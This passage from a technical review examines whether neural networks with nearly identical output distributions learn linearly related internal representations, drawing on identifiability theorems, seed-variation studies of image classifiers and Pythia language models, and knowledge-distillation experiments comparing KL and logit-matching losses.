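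Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the decoder is hard to check in a large network. They point to earlier work in which common regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances. The assumption is also doubtful for language models because an intermediate layer may hold information that the later layers discard. In that case, two different representations lead to the same output, and no finite L satisfies the condition.

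### Robustness when the data come from hidden variables

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) relaxes a different assumption. Its setting has no labels. Hidden variables S generate the observations X through an unknown mixing function, and the aim is to recover S from the distribution of X alone. For example, S might be the position and angle of an object, and X a photograph of it.

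Recovering the hidden variables is impossible for arbitrary mixing functions. Earlier work showed that they can be recovered, up to reordering and reflection, if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing function is a local isometry, meaning that it preserves small distances exactly. Buchholz and Schölkopf allow the function to deviate from a local isometry by an amount Θ, the local distortion averaged over the space of hidden variables. They assume that the hidden variables S take values in a bounded, connected region, where their density is never zero or infinite.

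Many models could generate the same observations, so the selected model is the one whose inverse is closest to a local isometry. The hidden variables it recovers differ from the true ones by a rotation, a shift and an error of at most a constant times Θ. The proof uses a rigidity theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials, by which a map close to some rotation at every point is close to a single rotation overall.

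If the hidden variables are also independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis then resolves the rotation by looking for directions along which the data are statistically independent. Under the best one-to-one matching between recovered and true variables, their average correlation is at least 1 − CΘ² for small Θ. The constant C does not depend on the mixing function's distortion.

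These theorems do not apply to next-token models, which have labels and no assumed hidden variables. They also assume that the distribution of X is known exactly. Buchholz and Schölkopf warn that when the observations have more dimensions than the hidden variables, robustness to noise or finite samples would need extra regularisation. This is because John Nash proved that local isometries can come arbitrarily close to any surface. Their guarantee therefore allows for a slightly wrong assumption about the mixing function, but not for a slightly wrong distribution.

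Buchholz and Schölkopf give a general explanation of why some exact theorems fail under small changes. A theorem may hold for a restricted class of functions, such as piecewise linear functions, that can still approximate any continuous one-to-one function as closely as we like. The class then contains near-copies of the solutions it was supposed to exclude. A related problem arises with the rearranged circle. As ρ grows, both arrangements approach the same limit, but no softmax model reaches it, so the exact theorem never applies there. A probability floor keeps models away from that limit.

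One experiment in the same paper shows that training may favour one solution when several fit the data almost equally well. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated two-dimensional data with a piecewise linear function that twisted a Gaussian cloud by an angle that depended on the distance from its centre. The twisted cloud had almost the same distribution as the original. They then started training a variational autoencoder, a common generative model, from the true solution. During training, the model lost the twist and learned a simple rotation or reflection instead. The twisted solution was identifiable in theory, but the learning signal was too weak to overcome the training method's bias toward simple functions.

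*Beyond ICA* (2026) is closer to our question because it covers nearly equal data distributions, though it too concerns hidden variables. It compares distributions by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Consider models that satisfy the identifying conditions by a fixed margin and have limited complexity. If the distance between two such models' data distributions is small, their mixing functions and hidden distributions are also close, up to a single rotation or reflection. The remaining difference tends to zero as the distance does.

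Like the probability floor, the margin excludes models that only just satisfy the exact theorem. Smaller margins also require more samples. In a numerical illustration in *Beyond ICA*, a statistical test needed 29 samples to distinguish the true mixing function from a competitor at a margin of 0.64, and 29,211 at a margin of 0.02. For next-token models, no comparable theorem yet gives a usable guarantee from KL divergence at the probability floors that a large vocabulary allows.

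## Do separately trained networks show the effect?

The theorems allow two networks with nearly equal outputs to have different representations, but they don't establish whether training ever produces such a pair. A direct test would be to train several networks separately, find pairs with a small KL divergence and measure how well a linear map relates their embeddings. Researchers have come fairly close to this test with image classifiers, but not with language models.

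### Image classifiers that order their classes differently

In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten networks, each with a different random seed, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each network, a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, computed the embeddings, and a second, small network computed the unembeddings. The embeddings and unembeddings were two-dimensional, so the researchers could plot them directly.

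In every network, photographs of the same class formed a cluster, but the order of the clusters varied. "Automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten networks, as were "cat" and "dog". "Airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five. In four others "frog" lay between them, and in the last network the order was more thoroughly rearranged.

The order was not random either. If ten classes lie around a circle in random order, any given pair has a 2/9 chance of being neighbours, so a pair would almost never be neighbours ten times out of ten. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that cars and trucks look so similar in photographs that a network would perform worse if it placed them far apart, and that other classes have several equally good positions.

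In one pair of networks from the paper, the test losses are almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18 nats, but the mCCA between their embeddings is only 0.55. "Truck" lies between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other.

These two networks perform equally well, but their output distributions are far apart, with a KL divergence of 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other. For comparison, a classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30 nats, and the five-label circle has a divergence of only 0.65 nats at ρ = 3. The pair therefore shows that equal performance does not imply similar representations, but it doesn't show that trained networks with a small KL divergence can have dissimilar representations. To show that, we would need a pair with a divergence of perhaps 0.01 nats and a low mCCA.

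The networks could agree closely on most photographs and still have an average divergence of 1.13 nats. The average would be the same if they gave nearly the same probabilities for 90% of the photographs and confidently disagreed on the other 10%, with a divergence of about 11 nats on each. Measuring the divergence on each photograph would show whether this is the case.

The mCCA of 0.55 also indicates less similarity than it may seem to. If two networks each placed ten equally common, tight clusters evenly around a circle, in unrelated random orders, their mCCA would average about 0.4, because two random orders of so few clusters usually match to some extent. The five-label example has an mCCA of exactly 0 only because its second order was chosen to produce that value.

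In two dimensions, each class on a circle has only two neighbours, so the network has to settle on an order. With nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far from each other, and any reordering of them is a rotation or reflection, which leaves mCCA at 1. An ordinary ten-class image classifier with hundreds of dimensions has room for this arrangement. A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so, like the two-dimensional network, it has to place some tokens closer together than others.

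### Wider networks on synthetic data

Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether larger networks agree more closely. They drew 20,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, cut the plane into slices like a pie and gave opposite slices the same label, using 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. For each number of labels, they trained networks with layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, using 20 random seeds for each width, and kept only those with an accuracy above 90%. The embeddings again had two dimensions.

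As the networks became wider, the average LLV distance between their outputs fell, and so did the average dissimilarity of their representations, measured by d_SVD. Both measures also varied less from pair to pair. The two measures were related even among networks whose outputs were too far apart for the theoretical bound to apply.

This relationship follows partly from how the measures are defined, because both d_SVD and the LLV distance depend only on the outputs. The mCCA between the embeddings would have been a more independent check.

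The accuracy filter also affected narrow networks more than wide ones. With 4 labels, 19 of the 20 networks passed at width 16 and all passed at the other widths. With 18 labels, only 10 passed at width 64, and the researchers left out the narrower widths because fewer than five networks passed. The comparison therefore includes only the more accurate narrow networks. If the excluded networks were also the most unusual, the filter makes narrow networks look more alike than they are.

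The data may also leave little freedom in the order of the labels. As a point moves gradually from one slice into the next, its embedding moves gradually too. If the two labels were not neighbours in the embedding space, the embedding would have to cross a third label's region or pass close to the origin, where the network's predictions are uncertain. Either would reduce accuracy near the border. CIFAR-10 has few photographs halfway between a truck and a ship, so a network loses little accuracy by separating those classes. The experiment shows that wide networks find similar solutions when one order fits the data best, but they may not when several orders fit equally well.

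### Linear similarity in earlier experiments

Roeder and colleagues had already measured linear similarity between separately trained networks in 2020. In their simplest experiment, a trained network assigned points in the plane to 18 classes, and two new networks of the same design learned to predict those labels, so they could in principle match the true distribution exactly. The linear similarity (mCCA) between their two-dimensional embeddings came within a small error of its maximum after about 4,000 steps.

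A second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs without their labels. Each network received the upper part of a photograph and had to pick the matching lower part from a set of alternatives. Linear similarity between pairs of networks rose during training, and it was higher with more data and with more hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

In a comparison of the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the final embeddings were more linearly related between models than the representations at three earlier layers. This fits the identifiability theorem, which covers only the final embeddings. However, the comparison is a limited test of the theorem because the models differed in size as well as random seed, so the version for models of equal width did not apply.

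Roeder and colleagues also applied principal component analysis before computing the canonical correlations, a combination called SVCCA. They kept the 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variation in each model. This removes directions that are mostly noise, but can also remove weak directions in which the models really differ. A high score with 16 directions shows only that the models are similar along their strongest directions.

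The GPT-2 experiment also didn't measure how close the models' outputs were. The four sizes use the same tokens, so the researchers could have computed the KL divergence between their outputs on the same sentences. Without it, we can't tell whether the final embeddings were more similar or less similar than we would expect from the outputs.

### Language models trained from different seeds

Researchers can now compare language models that differ only in their seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs use the same collection of text, but the seed determines the initial weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences.

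The final models often gave different answers to multiple-choice questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 for the rest of training. On questions with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

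To study the representations, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of text, such as parts of speech, sentiment and topic. Each probe used a weighted combination of all the model's layers. The probes' scores were similar across seeds, and the researchers concluded that the representations were also similar.

Similar probe scores are weaker evidence than a direct comparison. In the five-label circle, a linear probe can pick out any single label perfectly in both models, even though their mCCA is 0. The difference appears only when a probe has to detect a combination such as "label 1 or label 2". A linear probe can do this in the first model, where the two labels are neighbours, but not in the second, where another label lies between them. Similarly, seven well-chosen properties could be easy to detect in every Pythia run even if other properties are not.

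The study also measured angles between probe subspaces from consecutive checkpoints of the same run. These angles fell to about 20 degrees late in training, which shows that each run's representation stabilizes, but not that different runs reach the same one.

Fehlauer and colleagues measured KL divergence between copies at each model size, using five of the ten seeds. Tokens ranked near the middle by divergence had values of about 0.41. If the unit is bits, this equals 0.28 nats. In either unit, the value is close to the 0.3 nats per token estimated for the 410-million-parameter models. They did not compare the copies' internal representations.

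One of the runs Fehlauer and colleagues used may have raised the average. They used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and Van der Wal and colleagues identified seed 3 of the 410-million-parameter model as an outlier whose loss suddenly spiked during training. Four of the ten pairs at that size include seed 3.

The smallest models also show that average KL divergence can be weak evidence about representations, because the same value can accompany very different amounts of shared learning. Their copies ended training about as far apart in KL divergence as they had started. At the start, the copies were close only because their untrained outputs were all nearly uniform. Their embeddings came from independent random weights, so there was no reason to expect a linear map to relate them. By the end, the copies had learned the same language from the same text.

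### A direct comparison of two Pythia models

In 2026, Nelson and colleagues compared the embeddings of two 160-million-parameter Pythia models. They fitted several kinds of map from one model's embeddings to the other's, then divided the average error by the largest distance between any two embeddings. They did the same for a pair of ResNet-18 classifiers.

| Best map of each kind | Error, Pythia pair | Error, ResNet-18 pair |
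|---|---|---|
| Reordering coordinates and flipping signs | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Rotation or reflection with rescaling | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the Pythia models excellent, but whether an error of 0.131 is small depends on how the embeddings are spread out. If they vary equally in all 768 directions, predicting the average embedding for every input would give an error of about 0.7, and the linear map would leave about 4% of the variance unexplained. If a few unusual inputs make the largest distance from the average five times the typical distance, the same prediction would give an error of 0.2, and the linear map would leave about 43% unexplained. The researchers also measured the error on the same inputs they used to fit the map, which makes the fit look better than it would on new text.

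The best linear map from one network's representations to the other's has only slightly lower error than the best rotation with rescaling. Equal outputs would not explain this, because networks can have equal outputs even when the relative sizes of directions in their representations differ. Something else in training seems to make those sizes similar.

The next table summarises the studies that measured outputs, representations or both.

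| Networks | Difference between outputs | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-10 classifiers (Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) | KL divergence of 1.13 and 1.12 nats | mCCA of 0.55 |
| Four sizes of GPT-2 (Roeder and colleagues) | Not measured | Higher in the final embeddings than in earlier layers |
| Pythia, ten seeds per size (van der Wal and colleagues) | κ of about 0.5 between answers | Similar probe scores |
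| Pythia, five seeds per size (Fehlauer and colleagues) | About 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking | Not measured |
| Pythia, two 160-million-parameter models (Nelson and colleagues) | Not reported | Error of 0.131 after a linear map |

No published study appears to report both the logit distance and the linear similarity of separately trained language models. In their 2026 experiments, Nielsen and colleagues measured both, but only for student models that copy a teacher. We cannot simply combine the KL divergence from one Pythia study with the alignment error from another, because the two studies used different models and texts.

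### What could make representations similar besides the outputs?

If separately trained networks have similar embeddings, their similar outputs may be only part of the reason. The networks also share training data, an objective and a training method, each of which could favour some representations over others.

The data can determine which labels have to be close together. Cars and trucks are neighbours in all ten CIFAR-10 networks, probably because many photographs of them look alike. In the language-model studies, every copy learned from the same text, so those studies cannot separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared architecture or training method. Nielsen and colleagues noted in 2025 that representations often seem robust to changes in data, architecture and training method, and left explaining this broader pattern to future work.

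The training objective may also matter. Nelson and colleagues compared two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. After a linear map, the errors were 0.036 and 0.048, compared with 0.175 for the ResNet-18 classifiers. An autoencoder has to reproduce many details of each image, while a classifier only has to choose a label, so reconstruction may constrain the representation more. However, these networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the objective's effect.

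The same researchers tested whether the rearranged classes that Nielsen and colleagues had found could explain much of the mismatch between networks. They repeated their experiment with small autoencoders, which had two-dimensional representations of handwritten digits, but trained a separate set of networks on each digit. With only one digit, there were no classes to rearrange, so any mismatch caused by rearrangement should have disappeared. The results were similar to those for all ten digits together, so rearrangement did not seem to cause much of the mismatch.

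#### A shared early stage of training

Language models also go through a common early stage. Between about steps 16 and 256, the Pythia models in Fehlauer and colleagues' study learned how frequent each token is, and their outputs became much more alike. The outputs then began to diverge when the models started to use context, and stopped diverging when the models became better at using information from much earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues found similar later phases in BERT models trained from different seeds.

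Learning token frequencies in the early stage puts few constraints on the embeddings, so it need not give all copies a common structure that they then keep. A model that predicts the same frequencies in every context needs only one fixed embedding, as long as its dot product with each unembedding equals the logarithm of that token's frequency, up to a constant. This constrains the unembeddings along a single direction and does not constrain how the embeddings of different contexts relate to each other. The models learn those relations later, during the stage in which their outputs first diverge.

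#### Noise in the weights

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a two-layer network with no nonlinear operations, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but alters the hidden representation.

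Wide hidden layers allow even more freedom, because they can contain information irrelevant to the task as long as the second layer cancels its effect on the output. In one example, a network learned to place items in a hierarchy, and the researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly, although the distances between these representations no longer reflected the hierarchy.

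Braun and colleagues then found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom. Requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on new data does not, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which many pairs of weight matrices share.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose we add independent noise with variance σ² to every weight of a network with n outputs. To first order in σ², the average squared error increases by

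σ² × (n × average of ‖h‖² + ‖W₂‖² × average of ‖x‖²).

The first term comes from noise in the second layer, and the second from noise in the first layer. To keep the increase small, a network needs both short hidden vectors and small output weights. For example, a network with one hidden unit can copy its input using the weights 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Both pairs produce identical outputs, but the second pair is about 50 times as sensitive to noise in the weights.

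Braun and colleagues proved that if a network minimises ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the training inputs, the task determines its hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. The noise calculation gives the two terms different weights, but this changes only the overall size of the representation. The task also determines the representation up to a rotation or reflection if the network minimises ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that weight decay penalises. In both cases, the network no longer represents irrelevant information about the training inputs.

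This could explain the Pythia result, where a rotation with rescaling fits almost as well as any linear map. Training on small batches makes the weights fluctuate, and weight decay penalises large weights. Either could push separately trained copies to scale the directions of their representations in the same proportions. The same effects could also explain why the parts of embeddings that don't affect the outputs seem to be small in trained language models. Braun and colleagues found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks, but nobody has shown that they account for the similarity between Pythia models.

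However, noise in the weights would not prevent the rearrangement in the five-label circle. Both models have vectors of the same lengths, and renaming the labels turns one model into the other, so with five equally common kinds of input, noise and weight decay affect both equally. Noise and weight decay can favor one representation over others that differ from it by a linear map. But a small KL divergence also allows different arrangements of the labels, and which arrangement a model learns has to depend on the data or the path that training takes.

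## What happens to a teacher's representations when a student copies its outputs?

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which is usually larger. Unlike training two networks separately on the same data, this directly reduces the distance between their outputs. Researchers can also choose which measure of distance to reduce, so they can test whether the choice affects the student's representations.

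### Two losses for copying a teacher

The KL loss is the divergence d_KL(p, p′) from the teacher p to the student p′. The logit loss is the squared logit distance, or a similar measure such as the sum of absolute differences between the two models' logits. Ba and Caruana trained students to match logits in 2014, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published the KL version in 2015, combining it with the ordinary loss on the true labels. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2021 comparison by Kim, Oh and colleagues with showing that students generalise better when they match logits.

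The logit loss strongly corrects the student's errors on unlikely labels, where the gradient of the KL loss almost vanishes. Suppose the teacher gives a label a probability of 10⁻⁴, the student gives it 10⁻⁸, and they agree on the ratios between all the other labels. The gradient of the squared logit distance for that label is then about 18, compared with 0.0001 for the KL loss.

Many developers raise the temperature T of both models during distillation and multiply the KL loss by T² to keep the gradients from shrinking. When T is very large, this amounts to logit matching, because the KL divergence then measures the distance between the two models' logits.

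Method names can be confusing. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), for example, uses "logits distillation" to mean minimising the KL divergence between softmax outputs, rather than matching the logits themselves.

### When a probe on the teacher has a counterpart on the student

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proved that if a linear probe can detect some property in the teacher's embeddings, an equally good probe exists for the student when the logit distance between the two models is small enough.

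They define a concept as a function that gives each input a probability for each of C values, such as the possible colours of a bird's crest. A model encodes the concept linearly if some matrix of weights W and vector of constants b reproduce these probabilities exactly:

softmax(Wᵀf(x) + b) = the concept's probabilities for x

As before, let G be the m × k matrix of the teacher's centred unembeddings. If these span all m dimensions, we can write W = GV for some k × C matrix V. The theorem states that if the teacher encodes a concept linearly, then the best linear probe on the student's embeddings has an average KL divergence from the concept of at most

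½ ‖V‖² × d_logit²,

where ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which multiplying by V can lengthen a vector.

The proof uses the fact that the probe's scores are weighted sums of the teacher's logits, since Wᵀf(x) = VᵀGᵀf(x) = Vᵀu(x). Applying the same weights to the student's logits gives Vᵀu′(x), which is linear in the student's embedding and is therefore a linear probe on the student. The two probes' scores differ by at most ‖V‖ times the distance between the logit vectors. The KL divergence between the probes' predictions is at most half the squared difference between their scores.

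The size of V depends on where the teacher stores the concept. Suppose the squared logit distance is 0.1, the concept has two values, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3. If the concept lies along a direction where the logits have a variance of 4, then ‖V‖² is about 1.1 and the bound is 0.06 nats. If the variance is only 0.05, the probe has to amplify the logits much more, so ‖V‖² is 90 and the bound is 4.5 nats. The second bound is uninformative, because even a probe that always answers 50–50 has a divergence of at most 0.69 nats. The theorem therefore gives a much tighter bound for concepts that strongly affect the logits than for concepts that barely affect them.

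### Experiments with three kinds of student

Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained to minimise the KL divergence, the absolute logit differences or the squared logit distance. On each of three datasets, they trained five teachers from different random seeds, and then five students per teacher with each loss.

The synthetic dataset has seven classes of points in the plane, arranged in spirals so that no two classes are always neighbours. On this dataset, the teachers and students are small networks of the same design with two-dimensional embeddings. For CIFAR-100, the teachers are ResNet-50 networks and the students are smaller ResNet-18 networks, all with 50-dimensional embeddings.

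The third dataset, SUB, contains about 38,000 generated images of birds from 33 species. Each image also has a label for one of 33 attributes that the image generator altered, such as the colour of the crest. A pretrained vision model, DINOv2, converts each image into 768 numbers, from which the teachers and students compute 10-dimensional embeddings. The researchers trained the SUB teachers on both the species and the attributes.

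The table gives the average results on test data.

| Dataset | Student's loss | KL divergence from teacher | Logit distance | mCCA | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.046 | 77.0 | 0.580 | 99.9% |
| Synthetic | Absolute logit | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| Synthetic | Squared logit | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 | 49.2% |
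| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 | 49.3% |
| SUB | KL | 0.645 | 373 | 0.417 | 92.9% |
| SUB | Absolute logit | 0.151 | 34.0 | 0.993 | 92.2% |
| SUB | Squared logit | 0.173 | 32.0 | 0.994 | 91.9% |

On all three datasets, the students that matched logits had embeddings much closer to a linear transformation of the teacher's than the KL students did. Their d_rep, which directly measures distance from linear equivalence, was also lower by a factor of at least 19. Little of this difference showed in class accuracy, and on SUB the KL students were slightly more accurate than their teachers, whose accuracy averaged 91.5%.

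Of the trained networks, the synthetic KL students come closest to the five-label circle. Their KL divergence from the teacher is only 0.046 nats, yet mCCA is 0.58. In the plotted example, class 1 lies next to classes 2 and 6 in both the teacher and the student trained on absolute logit differences, but not in the KL student.

Chance could account for much of the KL students' mCCA, as it could for the CIFAR-10 networks. Two unrelated random orderings of seven clusters around a circle would give an average mCCA of about 0.47. Two unrelated arrangements of 100 classes in 50 dimensions would average about 0.64, because they must both fit in a space of only 99 dimensions. Classes in the CIFAR-100 networks overlap too much for that figure to apply directly, but it shows that a moderate mCCA is weak evidence of a shared arrangement.

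#### Recovering the birds' attributes

The largest practical difference was in how well linear classifiers could recover the altered attribute from the SUB embeddings. Accuracy was 92% for the teachers, 75% for students trained on absolute logit differences and 72% for those trained on squared differences. For the KL students it was about 6%, close to the 3% expected from guessing.

The students that matched logits still lost 17 to 20 percentage points, although their mCCA was above 0.99. With ten dimensions, an mCCA of 0.993 could come from nine perfect correlations and one of 0.93. If the attributes depend on a low-variance direction, a small mismatch there could cause many errors among the 33 attributes.

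The theorem may not guarantee even this level of recovery. A probe that gives all 33 attributes equal probability has a KL divergence of at most log 33, or 3.5 nats. At a logit distance of 34, the theorem's bound is lower than 3.5 nats only if ‖V‖ is below about 0.08. ‖V‖ could be that small, because the SUB logits seem to be large, but one would have to calculate it.

### How much of the difference comes from the loss?

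Nielsen and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is the wrong loss if representational similarity matters. Their experiments support this as practical advice for networks like the ones they tested, but are weaker evidence for the theoretical explanation, in which a student matches the teacher closely in KL divergence and still has different embeddings.

On the synthetic data and SUB, students trained to match the teacher's logits reached a lower KL divergence than students trained to minimize it. Their KL divergence was lower by a factor of 8 to 27 on the synthetic data and about 4 on SUB. The KL-trained students' embeddings may differ from the teacher's because the KL loss permits different embeddings, or because training had not reduced that loss far enough.

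The KL loss itself could explain the poor optimisation, because its tiny gradients for unlikely labels may cause training to stall. That would be a real disadvantage, but the theorem concerns what a small KL loss guarantees, not how easily training can reach one. Within each dataset, the researchers also used the same learning rate for all three losses, although the losses differ greatly in scale. A separately tuned learning rate, longer training or a higher temperature might have brought the KL students closer to the teacher.

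CIFAR-100 gives the cleanest comparison. All three groups of students have a KL divergence of about 1.3 nats from their teachers, but mCCA is 0.515 for the KL students and about 0.76 for the others. Poor minimisation of the KL loss cannot explain this gap, because the KL students have a slightly lower divergence than the others. But 1.3 nats is a large divergence, and the students classify about 5 percentage points fewer photographs correctly than their teachers. The result therefore shows that the loss affects representations when the outputs of students and teachers are far apart. The most direct demonstration of the theory would be groups of students with equally small KL divergences and different embeddings, but none of the three datasets has such groups.

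The SUB result also depends on how the researchers trained the teachers. Training on the attributes forced the ten-dimensional embeddings to record crest colour and similar details even where these did not help to identify the species. If the unembeddings span all ten dimensions, any such detail has some effect on the species logits, perhaps only on those of species to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. A student that copies every logit can recover the detail, but learning it does little to reduce a KL student's loss. A teacher trained only on species might not encode the attributes at all, and then no student could inherit them. SUB is therefore a favourable case for logit matching, although it resembles a realistic situation in which developers want a student to keep a property that they deliberately trained into its teacher.

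The reported uncertainties are probably also too small. The researchers combined the results for the five teachers by giving more weight to teachers whose students varied less, and their formula for the standard deviation ignores differences between the teachers' averages. This hardly matters for the main comparison, because the gaps in mCCA are so large, but it could matter for smaller differences, such as the one between the two logit losses.

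#### Copying noise

Nielsen and colleagues warn that the logit distance's sensitivity to unlikely labels is a drawback in distillation, because the student will learn noise if the teacher's logits for these labels are mostly noise. The experiments show little sign of harm to accuracy, but they involve at most 100 labels. Noise could make up far more of the loss for a language model, which has a much larger vocabulary.

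### Students with fewer dimensions than their teachers

Logit matching also sets a minimum size for the student. Let the teacher have m dimensions and the student m′, with m′ smaller than m. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

d_logit² ≥ μ₍ₘ′₊₁₎ + … + μₘ,

where μ₁ ≥ … ≥ μₘ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ, the matrix of products of the teacher's logits. Unlike a covariance matrix, it does not subtract the average logits first. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 0.05, for example, a two-dimensional student has a squared logit distance of at least 0.05, and a one-dimensional student at least 1.05.

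The bound has the same form as the reconstruction error in principal component analysis. The best possible student keeps the m′ directions in which the teacher's logits are largest and loses the rest. The largest GPT-2 model has 1,600 dimensions and the smallest has 768, so a student the size of the smallest must lose at least the 832 weakest directions of a teacher the size of the largest, however long it trains.

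KL divergence sets no comparable limit when the teacher is confident. If the teacher gives almost all the probability to one label on every input, a student with only two dimensions can achieve a tiny divergence for any number of labels by arranging them around a large enough circle.

Nielsen and colleagues varied the width of SUB students from 2 to 10 dimensions, using one teacher and five students per setting. KL students reached the teacher's class accuracy with three dimensions, while logit-matching students needed at least six. Extra dimensions then helped the logit-matching students recover the altered attributes, but hardly helped the KL students. A narrow student that has to reproduce every logit apparently uses some of its capacity on information it doesn't need to identify the species.

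### Do language models show the same effect?

Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. Other researchers have compared KL and logit losses on language models, but mainly to find out which produces the best text.

Kim and colleagues describe the problem with unlikely tokens similarly. In a sample of 16 sequences, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave only about one token per position a probability above 0.01 (0.0023% of all the token probabilities). In their three-token example, one model has the logits −1, −4 and 4 and another has 1, −9 and 6. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.002 nats, but the squared logit distance is about 33.

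Kim and colleagues propose a loss that compares the two models' log-ratios for every pair of tokens, so it ignores the arbitrary constant in the logits. If every pair has equal weight, the loss equals the squared logit distance divided by the number of tokens. By default, however, they weight both tokens in a pair by the student's probabilities, which again makes unlikely tokens count for very little. Their main results therefore do not test the logit distance.

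In a distillation of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a model with about 0.1 billion parameters, this loss gave an average score of 20.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. The KL loss scored 16.7 and the teacher 23.0. Plain logit matching was less reliable. In one test on arithmetic problems with a Gemma teacher and only 1,000 training examples, a version weighted by the student's probabilities solved none, compared with 24% for the KL loss. The new loss also solved none with its default weights, but it solved 26% when the teacher's probabilities replaced the student's for one token in each pair. The weighting strongly affected these scores, but the scores do not measure how similar the students' embeddings were to the teacher's.

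#### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Common practice in language-model distillation moves even further from the logit distance. Storing the teacher's full distribution for every position in a large training set takes a lot of space, so developers may save only the probabilities of the K most likely tokens, as *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) argues that this discards information in the tail of the distribution that the student needs, and proposes random sampling instead. The loss in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes the tokens outside the top K as a single combined probability.

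A combined probability for the unlikely tokens constrains their total but not the ratios between them. The K saved tokens and this total fix only K log-ratios in each context. K may be far smaller than the embedding dimension, although different contexts constrain different tokens. We therefore expect these methods to preserve representations no better than the full KL loss does, but the arguments for including the tail are based on the student's performance, not on measurements of its embeddings.

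#### Representations that drift during distillation

*Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements. The researchers converted most of the weights of Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to a 4-bit format that saves memory but reduces accuracy. They then trained this compressed model as the student, with the original as its teacher, by minimising the KL divergence over the teacher's 8,192 most likely tokens.

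| Model | Score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | CKA with the original, average over layers | CKA with the original, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed, before distillation | 85.0 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| After KL distillation | 87.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| After KL distillation with an added CKA term | 88.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |

KL distillation recovered most of the lost accuracy but made the student's representations less like the teacher's. Adding a term that rewarded high CKA prevented this drift, so the student could have matched the teacher about as well without drifting. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the term also raised the mathematics score from 68.5 to 72.3.

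However, a drop in CKA does not show that the last layers have stopped being linearly related, because CKA is very sensitive to stretching. Stretching one of 1,000 coordinates with equal variance by a factor of 5.5 would lower CKA from 1 to about 0.74. Tu and colleagues did not train a student on logit distance either, so their results cannot separate the effect of the KL loss from that of further training.

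The same limitation applies to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which compares GPT-2 with its smaller student DistilGPT-2. CKA between student and teacher layers at the same relative depth is almost 1 in the early layers and 0.79 in the late ones. In both studies, the largest mismatch is near the output, even though the student learns to copy the output. That pattern is consistent with the theory, but testing the theory would require a linear fit between the final embeddings.

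#### Distillation through text

Some developers distil a model by training it on text the teacher wrote, without using the teacher's probabilities. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four models that DeepSeek had trained this way on about 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. He trained linear probes on the base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to the distilled versions.

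The probes still worked after distillation, even though it had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe requests by more than 30 degrees. Their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the main test set.

But this experiment compares each student with the model it started from, not with its teacher. Its success shows that training on another model's text can leave an existing representation largely usable, but not that the student acquired R1's representation. The starting weights also matter in Tu and colleagues' experiment, where the student began as a compressed copy of its teacher and had a last-layer CKA of 0.983 with it before distillation. A distilled language model may therefore resemble its teacher because they share a starting point, not because it learned to match the teacher's outputs.

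## What does this mean for claims that models converge on the same representations?

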